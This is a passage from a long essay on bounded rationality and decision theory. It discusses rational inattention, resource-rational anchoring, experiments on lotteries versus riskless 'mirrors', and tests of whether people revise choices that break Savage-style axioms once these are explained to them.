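Suppose a shopper is choosing between two insurance plans. One is worth $100 more than the other, but the shopper has no idea which, and λ is $50. Both q's are then one half, and the shopper picks the better plan with probability e²/(e² + 1), or 88 per cent. This takes about $16 worth of attention and raises the expected payoff by $38. Finding out for certain would raise the payoff by $50 but cost $35, a smaller net gain, so the shopper does best to accept a 12 per cent chance of buying the wrong plan. If the plans differ by only $10, the shopper should give the choice very little attention and will pick the better plan 55 per cent of the time.

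Andrew Caplin and Daniel Martin have applied this approach to frames, assuming that a frame changes what people learn about the options but not their preferences. Suppose the insurer's website marks one plan as recommended, and the shopper believes that recommended plans are better 70 per cent of the time. With $10 at stake, the shopper should take the recommended plan without looking at either, because the little attention that $10 justifies would not be enough to overturn the recommendation. With $100 at stake, the shopper should look, and will end up with the recommended plan 76 per cent of the time. In a 2017 paper on default options, Caplin and Martin called choosing without looking "dropping out", and found signs of it in an experiment that used decision time as a measure of attention.

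Caplin and Martin also have a way to test whether people are making good use of what they notice. Take all the occasions on which people chose a certain option, and ask whether they would have done better on average by switching to another option every time. For example, suppose that plan A is better for 100 shoppers and plan B for another 100, with the same amount at stake for everyone. These are the results under two page layouts:

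| | Plan A is better: choose A | Plan B is better: choose A | Share of A's buyers for whom A is better |
|---|---|---|---|
| First layout | 95 of 100 | 60 of 100 | 61% |
| Second layout | 40 of 100 | 60 of 100 | 40% |

Under the first layout, many shoppers buy A when they would have been better off with B. But neither A's buyers nor B's buyers would gain as a group by switching, so limited attention could explain their choices. Under the second, A's buyers would do better on average if they all switched to B. No limit on attention can explain that, because they could switch without learning anything more.

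This partly answers Tversky and Kahneman, since people's choices can fail the test. But the observer has to know which option is better, and in the disease problem neither programme saves more lives on average. People also have little to learn from a short description of each programme. Inattention could explain the part of the framing effect that disappeared in DeKay's 2026 experiment when the descriptions gave both halves of each result. The part that remained is harder to explain this way, since readers had nothing left to work out. The theory also doesn't explain why people who notice only the deaths would want to gamble, which depends on how they feel about losses.

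### Deriving a bias from the cost of time

In Lieder and Griffiths's programme, researchers try to predict both whether people will make a mistake and in which direction. They begin with the problem a mental process has to solve. They list the procedures the mind might use and the time and effort each would take, work out which one best balances accuracy against those demands, and compare its predictions with what people do. If the predictions fail, they revise their assumptions and try again.

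People's numerical estimates tend to stay too close to the number they start from, which is called anchoring. For example, someone guessing when George Washington became president may start from 1776 and move to a later year, but not far enough. In *Burn-in, bias, and the rationality of anchoring*, Lieder, Griffiths and Goodman (2012) assume that the mind reaches an estimate through a chain of small, partly random adjustments. If the chain is long enough, the starting number no longer affects the estimate. But people can make reasonably accurate decisions well before that point, and each adjustment takes time, so it may be best to stop while the estimate is still biased towards the starting number.

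A simplified version shows why. Let D be the usual distance between the starting number and the answer that unlimited thought would give. Suppose each adjustment leaves a fraction r of the remaining distance, so that after t adjustments the estimate is still wrong by D · rᵗ. If each unit of error costs e and each adjustment costs c, the total loss is

L(t) = e · D · rᵗ + c · t.

Another adjustment is worthwhile only as long as the error it removes costs more than the time it takes:

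e · D · rᵗ · (1 − r) > c.

The left side gets smaller with every adjustment and the right side doesn't, so the person should always stop before the error reaches zero. With D = 40, r = ½, e = 1 and c = 3, the losses are:

| Adjustments | Error left | Cost of time | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 0 | 40 |
| 1 | 20 | 3 | 23 |
| 2 | 10 | 6 | 16 |
| 3 | 5 | 9 | 14 |
| 4 | 2.5 | 12 | 14.5 |

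Three adjustments are best. If the right answer is 100, a person who starts at 60 stops at 95, and a person who starts at 140 stops at 105. Both used the best procedure, and their answers differ by 10 only because they started from different numbers.

If the penalty for time is four times as large, one adjustment is best and the answers are 80 and 120. If the penalty for errors is ten times as large instead, seven adjustments are best and both answers are within half a unit of 100. Lieder, Griffiths and colleagues (2017) tested these predictions by varying the two penalties separately. People adjusted less when the time penalty was higher and more when the error penalty was higher. Lieder and colleagues concluded that people came close to the best trade-off between speed and accuracy.

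This is a much better explanation than a general appeal to effort, because it predicts which way the estimates will be wrong and how the error changes with two costs that a researcher can control. But a person who knew that they usually stopped short could adjust their final answer a little further with almost no effort. The explanation therefore works only if people can't easily correct for this habit, even when, as with 1776, they know which side of the answer they started on. Anchoring was also one of the four errors in the Nairobi study, where very large payments came nowhere near removing it. People may trade time for accuracy well in an experiment designed around that trade and less well in others.

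### Gambles without the risk

If people depart from expected value because gambles are hard to evaluate, they should make the same mistakes with complex problems that involve no risk. Oprea (2024), in *Decisions Under Risk are Decisions Under Complexity*, tested this by asking people to value sets of 100 boxes containing money. Under one rule, a computer would open one box at random and pay the amount inside, which makes the set a lottery. Under the other, the person would receive the average of all 100 boxes. Oprea calls this riskless version the lottery's mirror. If 90 boxes hold $25 and the other ten are empty, the lottery is a 90 per cent chance of $25, while the mirror pays exactly $22.50, so valuing the mirror at any other amount is a mistake.

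In the main experiment, 184 people valued 12 lotteries and their mirrors. With lotteries, they showed the pattern behind prospect theory's decision weights: compared with the average payoff, they overvalued small chances of a gain and undervalued large ones, and did the reverse with losses. With mirrors, this pattern was 97 per cent as strong overall, and apparent loss aversion was about 80 per cent as strong. People who showed more of these patterns with lotteries usually showed more with mirrors (a correlation of 0.62). Only 14 per cent of people showed the patterns with lotteries alone, as the usual theories of risk predict.

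Using four boxes instead of 100 made the arithmetic easier but had little effect. Oprea suggests that people were avoiding the effort of setting the problem up properly, rather than the effort of doing the sums. In another version, university students who could earn five times as much showed weaker patterns with both lotteries and mirrors. That fits the prediction about stakes, but the students also had more mathematical training than the online participants, so the higher pay may not have been the reason. Oprea calls the wrong valuations mistakes but leaves open whether they were the best people could do given the effort that thinking takes.

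Daniel Banki, Uri Simonsohn, Robert Walatka and George Wu replied in 2025 that many participants had been confused, a criticism Simonsohn explained on the research-methods blog Data Colada. Three-quarters of the participants made at least one mistake in the comprehension questions. Among those who made none, the median valuation of a mirror was what it would pay, while the median valuations of lotteries followed prospect theory. Many participants also gave incoherent answers. About 21 per cent valued a 10 per cent chance of $25 above a 90 per cent chance, compared with about 3 per cent in earlier experiments.

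Random answers can also look like prospect theory. Someone who picks an arbitrary value between $0 and $25 will usually overvalue a mirror that pays $2.50 and undervalue one that pays $22.50. The same people will do this with lotteries, which could produce the correlation between the two tasks.

Oprea (2025), in *Initial Reply to Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu (2025)*, objected that medians hide much of what people did. Among participants with no comprehension errors, the average valuation of mirrors still differed significantly from the right answer in the direction prospect theory predicts, and about three-quarters of individual errors went the same way. The correlation with lotteries also remained. He added that the comprehension questions were meant to train participants, who had to correct each wrong answer and made fewer mistakes as they went on, so an early mistake didn't prove lasting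 confusion. In *Reply to Data Colada*, he denied wanting to replace prospect theory, which describes behaviour whatever its cause.

The two sides disagree about why a minority of people value mirrors incorrectly, but both can be right about the numbers. If most people value a mirror correctly and the rest answer more or less at random, the median will be correct and the average will lean towards what prospect theory predicts.

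In a newer study, Bernheim and colleagues gave 1,200 people choices between two bags of 100 tickets, with a display and comprehension questions based on Oprea's. In the lottery version, people received the amount on one ticket drawn at random. In the riskless version, they received the average of all the tickets. Half the participants also saw a reminder that the riskless choices involved no risk. In the simpler choices, every ticket in one bag had the same amount on it, so its value was obvious. In the riskless version, that bag was the better one half the time. The table covers each person's first set of choices.

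| | Lotteries: took the safe bag | Riskless: took the bag with the obvious value | Riskless: mistakes in all choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reminder | 78% | 60% | 31% |
| Reminder | 76% | 53% | 27% |
| At least one comprehension error | 75% | 58% | 34% |
| No comprehension errors | 81% | 49% | 8% |

People who understood the instructions were very cautious with lotteries and made few mistakes when there was no risk, so their caution is unlikely to come from the difficulty of working out an average. Bernheim and colleagues conclude that people who treat the riskless choices like lotteries do so mainly because they think the choices really are lotteries. But their study tested choices between pairs of options, while Oprea asked for valuations, which may be harder to give.

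The same experiment has more direct evidence of the cost of thinking. Some participants said that calculating would have helped them with the riskless choices but took too much time or effort. They made mistakes in 45 per cent of those choices, compared with 21 per cent for people who said they had calculated. But they took the bag with the obvious value only 56 per cent of the time, so they didn't look especially cautious. This supports Tversky and Kahneman's view that the cost of thinking doesn't explain the details of people's choices.

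### Doubt about one's own best choice

People sometimes know that they haven't thought a choice through. In *Cognitive Uncertainty* (2023), the economists Benjamin Enke and Thomas Graeber asked people how certain they were that their decision was the best one by their own preferences. This differs from uncertainty about how a gamble will turn out, because a person can know the exact odds and still be unsure what the gamble is worth to them.

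Enke and Graeber propose that people who feel unsure move their answer towards a middle value, or default:

answer = w · (result of the person's own reasoning) + (1 − w) · (default),

where w is lower when the person trusts their reasoning less. Suppose someone who values gambles at their average payoff has a default of $12.50 and a w of 0.7. On average, they will value a 10 per cent chance of $25 at $5.50 instead of $2.50, and a 90 per cent chance at $19.50 instead of $22.50. This is the same pattern that prospect theory explains with decision weights. It can also be a sensible way to answer, because relying less on a rough calculation reduces the average size of the error.

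Their experiments fit this account. People who were less certain responded less to differences in probability, both when they valued gambles and when they revised their beliefs. Making the problems more complicated had a similar effect.

An observer can't assume that low confidence marks a choice as a mistake. In Bernheim and colleagues' main experiment, people took the safer lottery in 78 per cent of choices when they rated their confidence at 50 or more out of 100, but in only 43 per cent when they rated it lower. If low confidence did mark mistakes, the mistake would usually be choosing the riskier lottery. But comparing lotteries with riskless choices seemed to show that caution was the mistake.

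Bernheim and colleagues then asked another 600 people why they weren't completely confident. For half of the lottery choices, the main reason was that the chosen option might turn out badly. The main reason suggested that people could have chosen better, such as when they had used a shortcut, for 22 per cent of lottery choices and 52 per cent of riskless ones. When the researchers used a more precise question from Enke's work, the figure for lotteries rose to 38 per cent. Low confidence may still predict how people respond to probabilities, as Enke and Graeber found, but it often has nothing to do with the effort of thinking.

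In *Valuations Under Tradeoff Complexity*, Shubatt and Yang (2026) present a model in which errors in valuing gambles come from the difficulty of comparing a risky option with a price. The model can explain several patterns that are hard to reconcile with the main theories of risk preference. If they are right, part of what Oprea measured may come from having to name a price for a gamble, which few people do outside a laboratory.

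### The trouble with pricing thought

Working out which procedure is best also takes effort. In the first example, the better procedure beat the other by only 0.5. If the effort of comparing them amounts to 1, the person is better off picking either one without comparing them. But working out whether the comparison is worth making takes effort too. The economist John Conlisk discussed this regress in a 1996 survey of bounded rationality. However many levels a person adds, the top one always involves a calculation whose effort they have left out.

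People don't have to do these calculations to meet the standard, just as they don't have to calculate utilities to maximise expected utility. They can learn from experience which shortcuts work, and an observer can check whether their habits are good. This avoids the regress for familiar problems such as grocery shopping. It is less convincing for someone choosing a cancer treatment, who has probably never faced a similar decision and so hasn't been able to learn how much thought to give it.

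Savage had a deeper doubt. He suspected that any attempt to include the cost of thinking would lead to paradox, though he couldn't prove it. In a 1967 paper, he imagined a person who has to bet on a remote digit of π. If the prize is $10 and calculating the digit would take $20 worth of effort, the sensible thing is to guess, with a one-in-ten chance of winning. But Savage's theory requires people to act on everything that follows from what they know, and the digit follows from the definition of π. A person who obeyed the theory fully would already be certain of the digit, so the theory can't represent the one-in-ten chance that makes guessing sensible.

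Simon's objection was more practical. To decide whether more thought is worthwhile, people need to know how much time and effort it will take and what they will gain, and they usually know neither. In the first example, the person would have to know before redescribing the problem that doing so leads to an average payoff of 10. A satisficer only needs a threshold for what counts as good enough.

The easiest mistake with this theory is to choose the costs after seeing the behaviour. In the anchoring example, a person who starts at 60 and stops at 80 has done the best they could if each adjustment costs between 10 and 20. Stopping at 95 is also best if each adjustment costs between 2.5 and 5. An observer who can choose any cost can therefore excuse almost any estimate between the starting number and the right answer. The revision step in Lieder and Griffiths's method carries the same risk unless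 the revised model then successfully predicts something new.

The remedy is to measure or set the costs separately, as Lieder and colleagues did when they varied the costs of time and error. *Advancing rational analysis to the algorithmic level* (Lieder and Griffiths, 2020), a reply to critics, describes resource-rational analysis as a method for understanding how people think. A researcher can use it without assuming that everyone thinks in the best possible way. But without that assumption, a model that fits a person's behaviour isn't enough to show that the person was rational.

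Bernheim and colleagues avoid part of this difficulty by separating mistakes from improvable choices. A choice is improvable if someone with the same information and aims but unlimited ability to calculate would choose differently. An improvable choice may not be a mistake, because the person's shortcut could have been the best one given the effort of calculating. It can still be worth improving. If a million people each save an hour by accepting a poor pension plan, their choices may be reasonable, but one adviser could do the work once and help them all.

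### Rational inquiry and irrational results

Some reasoning is impossible in practice, however much time and effort a person gives it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Resource Bounded Agents* gives an example from the philosopher Christopher Cherniak. A person with only 140 independent beliefs would have to check about 1.4 × 10⁴² combinations of true and false to be sure they were all consistent, which would take a very fast supercomputer 20 billion years. One response is that complete consistency can't be the right standard for people. Another is to keep it as an ideal and say that people are more rational the closer they come to it.

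In *Why bounded rationality (in epistemology)?*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2023) defends the first approach by comparing thinking with physical action. Nobody has a duty to lift a five-ton boulder, and it may be irrational to walk from Oxford to London when there is a train, even for someone who could walk that far. Similarly, people can't have a duty to do reasoning that is beyond them, and it may be irrational to do a long calculation that takes time from something more important. On this view, coming closer to the ideal isn't always an improvement. A person who spent every evening checking their beliefs for consistency would have fewer contradictions but might well be less rational.

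Thorstad wants philosophers to give more attention to how people inquire, as well as to the beliefs they end up with. One reason is that rules about belief often don't allow for the time that thinking takes. If a rule requires people to believe whatever their evidence supports, they seem to break it while they are still considering new evidence. To say how long a delay is reasonable, we first have to ask how a person should consider the evidence.

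He argues that good inquiry often uses shortcuts that ignore some of the evidence. They can take much less effort than a full analysis and be nearly as accurate, or sometimes more accurate. Whether a shortcut is rational depends on how well it works across the kind of problems a person uses it for, since a single result may be luck. A critic therefore has to show that the shortcut fails often under the conditions in which people normally rely on it, not just that it failed in an experiment.

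The philosopher Jennifer Carr objects that standards of this kind may be mere conventions, because many sets of rules for forming beliefs are equally good and a society has to settle on one that its members can remember and follow. Thorstad replies that this is a problem only for theories that base rationality on what a society has agreed. A theory of bounded rationality can instead judge inquiry by how accurate it makes a person's beliefs or how much good it does. This makes the standard less arbitrary, but an observer still has to decide which limits count. Laziness, for example, makes thinking harder, but few people would accept it as an excuse.

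Thorstad distinguishes two ways to judge a bad result of good inquiry. On the indirect reading, which he attributes to Simon, a belief is rational if it came from a rational process. On the direct reading, which he adopts in the paper, we judge the process and the belief separately. So someone can inquire in the best way available and still end up with an irrational belief that they could have avoided only by wasting effort.

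The direct reading suits framing effects better. A person might choose the sure programme when the outcomes are described as people "saved", but the gamble when the same outcomes are described as people who "die". Accepting each description as given may have been a sensible way to answer a hypothetical question, even though the two preferences may be inconsistent. The effort required can explain why the person never looked for the second description, but it is a much weaker excuse once someone has shown them both descriptions and explained that they mean the same thing.

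## Asking people to reconsider

An observer can ask someone who now understands that both descriptions mean the same thing whether they still stand by both choices. The decision theorists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler used this question to define irrationality, proposing that behaviour is irrational for a person if they would want to change it once someone had explained it to them. The same choice can then be irrational for one person and rational for another, as Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026) point out about Gilboa's 2010 version of the definition in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*.

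Einhorn and Hogarth (1981) note that few people would call atoms irrational for breaking a physical law. We judge people differently because we assume they have goals. A person can also look back at a choice and decide that it didn't fit those goals, and the definition relies on this ability.

### Savage's second thoughts

At a Paris symposium in 1952, Allais put some choices to Savage, whose answers broke one of his own axioms. Savage's book contains a version with two choices:

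- $500,000 for sure, or a 10 per cent chance of $2,500,000, an 89 per cent chance of $500,000 and a 1 per cent chance of nothing
- an 11 per cent chance of $500,000, or a 10 per cent chance of $2,500,000

Savage at first preferred the sure $500,000 in the first choice and the chance of $2,500,000 in the second. He then pictured each option as a lottery with 100 tickets.

| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
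|---|---|---|---|
| First choice, safer option | $500,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| First choice, riskier option | Nothing | $2,500,000 | $500,000 |
| Second choice, safer option | $500,000 | $500,000 | Nothing |
| Second choice, riskier option | Nothing | $2,500,000 | Nothing |

Within each choice, tickets 12 to 100 pay the same whichever option Savage takes. For tickets 1 to 11, the two choices offer identical payoffs. Savage concluded that he should take the safer option both times or the riskier option both times. He preferred the safer one, so he reversed his second answer and wrote that he had "corrected an error".

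Savage had redescribed the gambles without learning anything new about the chances or the prizes. His new description made cancellation look obvious and drew attention away from the certainty in the first choice. Shafer's *Savage Revisited* (1986) treats any expected-utility analysis as only an argument that compares a decision to a gambler's decision in a game of pure chance, and he thinks other arguments are sometimes stronger. A tester who shows people only the ticket table may therefore be replacing one framing effect with another.

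### After hearing the arguments

MacCrimmon (1968), in *Descriptive and Normative Implications of the Decision-Theory Postulates*, tried the test on experienced business executives. He discussed their violations with them and gave considerations for and against each rule. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Descriptive Decision Theory*, the executives later corrected choices that broke transitivity and dominance, but were much less willing to give up the choices Allais and Ellsberg had described. This fits Tversky and Kahneman's view that cancellation is the least compelling of the four conditions.

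In 1974 Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky used written arguments instead of conversation. Students who had broken Savage's rule read a case for obeying it, and students who had obeyed it read a case for Allais's choices. Few changed their minds, and breaking the rule remained the most common pattern. But the study had only 29 students, and the gambles were imaginary.

Herweg and colleagues cite a 2024 repetition with real payments, which confirmed the result. In this larger experiment, 147 people chose, read an argument against their choice, and chose again.

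| First choices | Argument they read | Obeyed the rule afterwards | Broke the rule afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 87 people obeyed the rule | Allais's | 54 | 33 |
| 60 people broke the rule | Savage's | 32 | 28 |

The number of people breaking the rule went from 60 to 61 after the arguments, but many more of them now broke it in the same way. At first they had split fairly evenly between Allais's pattern and its opposite, for which nobody has a good argument. Afterwards, 50 showed Allais's pattern and 11 showed the opposite.

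These results are awkward for Gilboa and Schmeidler's definition. Taken literally, it implies that the original choice was irrational both for the 32 people who stopped breaking the rule and for the 33 who stopped obeying it. Some of them may have changed because people often answer differently when asked twice. Others may have been persuaded by the only argument they saw. Under the definition, a choice also isn't irrational if the person sticks to it because they didn't understand the explanation. The verdict means little unless the person understands the arguments on both sides and the tester checks that they do.

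### Letting people revise the rule

In *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) first showed 110 participants, mostly students, six rules illustrated with coloured circles. For each rule, participants could have a choice made for them according to the rule or make that choice themselves. Someone who accepted transitivity, for example, and chose A over B and B over C, would automatically receive A rather than C. Participants then made 33 choices between gambles. Whenever their choices conflicted with a rule they had accepted, they saw the rule and the choices side by side. They could change the choices, drop the rule, do both or do nothing, and any of these decisions could determine their pay.

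On average, about 85 per cent of people accepted each rule. But those who accepted a rule were no more likely to follow it. They broke it 30 per cent of the time, compared with 24 per cent for people who had rejected it, a difference that could be due to chance. The table shows what people did about the conflicts.

| Rule | Conflicts | Changed choices to fit the rule | Dropped the rule | Left the conflict |
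|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same choice when offered the same gambles again | 52 | 79% | 0% | 13% |
| Favourite of three options also preferred when one of the others is removed | 63 | 78% | 2% | 19% |
| Transitivity | 41 | 66% | 5% | 17% |
| Cancellation, when a shared part of both gambles changes | 22 | 55% | 0% | 41% |
| Cancellation, when both gambles are mixed with a third | 96 | 34% | 16% | 47% |
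| Dominance | 194 | 29% | 21% | 49% |
| All six | 468 | 47% | 13% | 37% |

(In the remaining cases, people changed both the choices and the rule, or changed their choices in a way that still broke the rule.)

Nielsen and Rehbeck interpret the 47 per cent as mistakes in the original choices. This figure depends heavily on which rules they tested most often, since dominance accounts for about two-fifths of the conflicts. Weighting all six rules equally would raise it to about 57 per cent.

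Dominance was the most popular rule, accepted by 90 per cent of people, yet surprisingly they corrected fewer violations of it than of any other rule. MacCrimmon's executives, by contrast, had corrected their violations of dominance. Nielsen and Rehbeck observe that people were least likely to resolve conflicts with the three rules that involve mixing gambles, perhaps because it was hard to see how their choices broke those rules. Someone who leaves such a conflict unresolved may not have understood it.

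Nielsen and Rehbeck included the opposite of each rule to test whether people would accept any rule a researcher offered. The opposite of transitivity, for example, says that someone who prefers A to B and B to C should prefer C to A. Only about 11 per cent accepted these absurd rules. When people's choices conflicted with one they had accepted, they dropped the rule in 35 per cent of cases and changed their choices to fit it in 20 per cent. This is good evidence that most people in the laboratory weren't just trying to please the researchers.

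A follow-up with 500 people online is less reassuring. It tested only the mixing version of cancellation and its opposite. Three-quarters of people accepted the rule and one-quarter accepted its opposite. But when people's choices conflicted with the one they had accepted, they treated the rule and its opposite almost identically.

| Online experiment | Changed choices to fit the rule | Dropped the rule | Left the conflict |
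|---|---|---|---|
| Cancellation | 31% | 24% | 40% |
| Its opposite | 31% | 22% | 41% |

If people revise their choices to fit an absurd rule as often as they do to fit cancellation, the revisions alone can't show that they found cancellation convincing. They may have been confused or wanted to look consistent with what they had already accepted.

### Mistakes or intentions

Herweg and colleagues changed this design and got nearly the opposite result. They left out the absurd rules, which might have made the ordinary ones look better by comparison, and called the rules "choice assistants". They also let people reconsider every choice related to a rule at once, including choices that hadn't broken it. Finally, they displayed the gambles so that people could see a reason to break the rules. In one example, a random draw decides which column pays out:

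| | 18% chance | 20% chance | 42% chance | 20% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First gamble | €0 | €30 | €9 | €0 |
| Second gamble | €9 | €9 | €0 | €30 |

Both gambles have a 20 per cent chance of €30. The first has a 42 per cent chance of €9 and the second only 38 per cent, so the first is better by the standard of stochastic dominance. But someone who takes the first gamble may end up with nothing when the second would have paid €30. A person who strongly wants to avoid regretting their choice in that case could choose the second.

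The main experiment had 237 participants and tested dominance, transitivity, consistency between equivalent gambles, and a version of cancellation. Herweg and colleagues counted a violation as a mistake if the person later corrected it and ended up accepting the rule, and as intentional if the person still broke the rule and ended up rejecting it. By this classification, about 70 per cent of the clear cases were intentional. The share was 45 per cent for dominance and 91 per cent for cancellation.

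Much of the disagreement with Nielsen and Rehbeck comes from whose choices each team counted. Nielsen and Rehbeck counted only revisions by people who had accepted the rule at the start. When Herweg and colleagues did the same, the intentional share fell by about 30 percentage points for each rule, to 13 per cent for dominance and 62.5 per cent for cancellation.

Both ways of counting can skew the number of intentional violations. Leaving out everyone who rejected a rule at the start removes many of the people most likely to break it on purpose. Herweg and colleagues count a violation as intentional if someone turns down the choice assistant, breaks the rule and then changes nothing, but that person may only have wanted to make their own choices. Nielsen and Rehbeck note that someone who agrees with a rule and expects to follow it anyway has little reason to let it choose for them. In about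 70 per cent of the cases that Herweg and colleagues call intentional, the person gave the same answer about the rule at the start and the end, so these people may never have reconsidered it.

How the gambles were displayed also mattered a great deal. About half of the 237 participants broke dominance at least once, but none of another 112 people did when they saw the same gambles as plain lists of prizes and chances. The lists made dominance easy to see, but they also hid the possible regret. More people broke transitivity and cancellation with the lists, however, and most of the clear violations still counted as intentional.

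### Showing one person both descriptions

Experiments on rules test framing only indirectly. Tversky and Kahneman report a more direct test in a note to their 1981 paper, in which 205 people answered both the two-stage game and the equivalent one-stage choice between $30 and $45.

| | One-stage: chose $30 | One-stage: chose $45 |
|---|---|---|
| Two-stage: chose $30 | 29 people | 83 people |
| Two-stage: chose $45 | 21 people | 72 people |

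The answers conflicted for 104 people, or 51 per cent. Of these, 83 switched in the direction that the pseudocertainty effect predicts and 21 switched in the opposite direction. The totals alone would have shown only that between 30 and 79 per cent switched. Asking the same people both questions therefore gives much better evidence about individuals, though it doesn't show what they thought about the conflict. The payments were imaginary, and Tversky and Kahneman don't mention telling anyone that the two problems had the same odds.

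In a survey about investing retirement savings, the economists Daniel Benjamin, Mark Fontana and Miles Kimball described the same decisions in different ways, explained where people's answers were inconsistent, and let them revise their answers. According to Herweg and colleagues, the revised answers moved, on average, towards what cancellation requires. The participants never saw the cancellation rule itself, so they weren't defending a principle they had already accepted. They could still have felt pressure to remove an inconsistency that a researcher had pointed out.

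Tversky and Kahneman thought that people want their preferences not to depend on how the options are described, but often don't know how to resolve the inconsistency when they find that their preferences do. They compared this to a traveller who sees first one mountain peak and then another look higher as he moves along the road. He knows that at least one impression is wrong, but not which peak is higher. The disease problem is harder to resolve than the paired gambles, because a person who sees both wordings still has to decide whether to take the sure programme or the gamble.

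Such a person may agree that the two answers are inconsistent but be unable to say which one was wrong. By Gilboa and Schmeidler's definition, the pair is irrational for them if they would like to change it, but neither answer is irrational on its own. An observer who reports that the person "should have chosen the sure programme" claims more than the person accepted.

### Setting up a fair test

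A researcher who explains the conflict in person can check whether people have understood it, but people may defer to an expert. Written explanations reduce the pressure to defer but make misunderstanding harder to notice. Nielsen and Rehbeck hoped that people who had accepted a rule beforehand would be taking their own advice rather than the researcher's. But these people may stick to the rule just to avoid contradicting themselves.

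The person should be able to reject the rule as well as change the choice. Otherwise they can only obey or look stubborn. They should also see arguments on both sides, for the same reason. In the 2024 repetition, 53 per cent of people who read Savage's argument switched to obeying the rule, and 36 per cent of those who read Allais's switched to the pattern it defended. If people had only wanted to please, they should have followed both arguments equally often, although one may have sounded more authoritative.

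Repeated questions also tire people. In a version of Nielsen and Rehbeck's experiment, people had to pay $1 to choose for themselves instead of using a rule. These people left 33 per cent of conflicts unresolved at their first opportunity and 65 per cent at their last. A tester who counts every unchanged choice as a deliberate rejection of the rule will overestimate how many people reject it.

A better test would therefore show people a few conflicts, each in both descriptions, and ask them to explain in their own words the arguments for and against changing. A comparison group would reconsider without seeing any argument, to show how many people change their choice without one. Asking again a week later would also help, since someone who reverts to the old choice may have been persuaded only briefly.

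### Whose judgement sets the standard

People who reconsider a choice need a standard to judge it by. Savage relied on his own reflection. Allais thought the evidence should include the choices people make, provided there are separate grounds for thinking those people rational. Mongin (2019), in *The Allais paradox*, stresses that Allais was making an argument about "the rational man", although later economists mostly used his example as evidence of how people behave.

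In 1981 the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen argued that ordinary people's intuitions set the standard for good reasoning, so no experiment could show them to be irrational. He built on Nelson Goodman's idea that rules of reasoning are justified if they fit the inferences we make and accept.

1. A rule of reasoning has no support except its fit with people's intuitions about which inferences are right.
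2. The intuitions that count are those of ordinary people, before anyone teaches them a theory.
3. Psychologists who want to describe people's underlying ability to reason must use the same intuitions. They set aside slips, much as a linguist ignores a speaker's stumbles when working out the grammar of a language.
4. The rules people ought to follow and the rules that describe their ability therefore come from the same evidence, and must agree.
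5. Experiments can reveal slips, ignorance or susceptibility to a trick, but they can't show that the underlying ability is faulty.

Cohen can accept that someone who gives conflicting answers to the disease problem has made an error, but he denies that the error shows a defect in people's ability to reason. His second step also matters for the test by reflection, because it gives priority to untaught intuitions. Savage's first answers were closer to untaught intuitions than the ones he gave after drawing up his table.

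In a 1980 paper, the philosopher Stephen Stich and the psychologist Richard Nisbett attacked the first step by pointing out that some people accept the gambler's fallacy, the idea that black is more likely after a run of reds at roulette. If such a person still accepts it after thinking it over, the rule is bad even though it fits their intuitions. A defender of Cohen can reply that they would give it up after noticing that it conflicts with their other beliefs, such as that earlier spins don't affect later ones. But this prediction about people could be false. In his 1990 book *The Fragmentation of Reason*, Stich went further and asked why anyone should care whether their reasoning fits the standards they happen to have inherited. He proposed judging ways of reasoning by whether they help people get what they value.

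In *Without Good Reason* (1996), Edward Stein objects to the fourth step. If the rules have to fit only people's intuitions about particular inferences, bad rules can pass, as Stich and Nisbett showed. If they also have to fit the rest of what we know, including probability theory and philosophy, they no longer rest on the same evidence as a description of ordinary reasoning, so the rules and the description can disagree. The comparison with language also fails. Everyone in a casino can be wrong about the next spin, but the speakers of a language can't all be wrong about its basic grammar, because their usage determines it.

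The psychologists Keith Stanovich and Richard West tested the idea that errors are only random slips. In a 2000 paper, they argued that if this were so, errors on one problem shouldn't predict errors on another. In their data, people who did badly on one reasoning task tended to do badly on others, and on many tasks people with higher cognitive ability were more likely to give the standard answer. They also developed a suggestion by Slovic and Tversky that people who understand a good rule better should be more willing to accept it. So if more capable and reflective people reject the standard answer to a problem, researchers may have chosen the wrong standard.

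Research on framing gives this approach some support. When Stanovich and West gave students both versions of the disease problem, those who answered consistently tended to have higher scores on college admission tests. But they reported in 2008 that when each person saw only one version, higher ability did little to reduce the framing effect. Ability seems to help people resolve a conflict between two versions they have seen more than it helps them think of the other version themselves.

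The evidence for cancellation is weaker. In Nielsen and Rehbeck's online experiment, people with below-average scores on a test of cognitive reflection changed their choices to fit the rule in 36 per cent of conflicts and dropped the rule in 17 per cent. Those with above-average scores changed their choices in 27 per cent and dropped the rule in 30 per cent. Higher scorers were slightly more likely to accept the rule at the start, but this difference disappeared after allowing for how well people understood the instructions. By Stanovich and West's method, these results are a reason to doubt that everyone who breaks cancellation has made a mistake.

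The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers whether Condorcet's jury theorem could justify giving weight to a large majority even if no individual is an authority. If each of 101 people has a 60 per cent chance of answering a yes-or-no question correctly, and they err independently, the majority will be right about 98 per cent of the time. But someone who obeys cancellation in a single pair of choices hasn't voted for it as a rule. People who see the same misleading description also don't err independently, so a thousand of them may be hardly more reliable than one.

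Cohen's argument is a weaker defence against the charge of breaking invariance than it seems. If Tversky and Kahneman are right that ordinary people don't want a mere change of description to alter their preferences, then those people's own intuitions support invariance. Cohen would then also have to accept invariance as a standard, and a person fails it if they answer the two disease problems differently, learn nothing from the wording, and want to change one of their answers.

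## Measuring what the departure costs

A person can notice that two of their answers conflict, and want to change one, even if the conflict has done them no harm. In *How Bad Is Incoherence?* (2016), the psychologists Hal Arkes, Gerd Gigerenzer and Ralph Hertwig argue that observers should judge choices by how well they work in the world, not by whether they are consistent with one another. Someone who gives a 99 per cent chance that HIV does not cause AIDS, and a 1 per cent chance that it does, is consistent. Someone who gives a 99.9 per cent chance that it does, and a 1 per cent chance that it doesn't, is inconsistent, because the two add up to more than 100, but their beliefs are a much better guide to treatment. South Africa's government under Thabo Mbeki held beliefs like the first person's, and by one estimate its failure to provide drugs in time led to about 330,000 deaths.

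Tversky and Kahneman would not have disputed the example. In 1974 they wrote that "internal consistency is not enough" for judged probabilities to be rational, a line that Berg, Biele and Gigerenzer (2016) quote. The two sides disagree about whether consistency is necessary.

We can judge by results without outcome bias if we look at how well a way of choosing does on average rather than how one decision turned out.

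### An animal that cannot maximise

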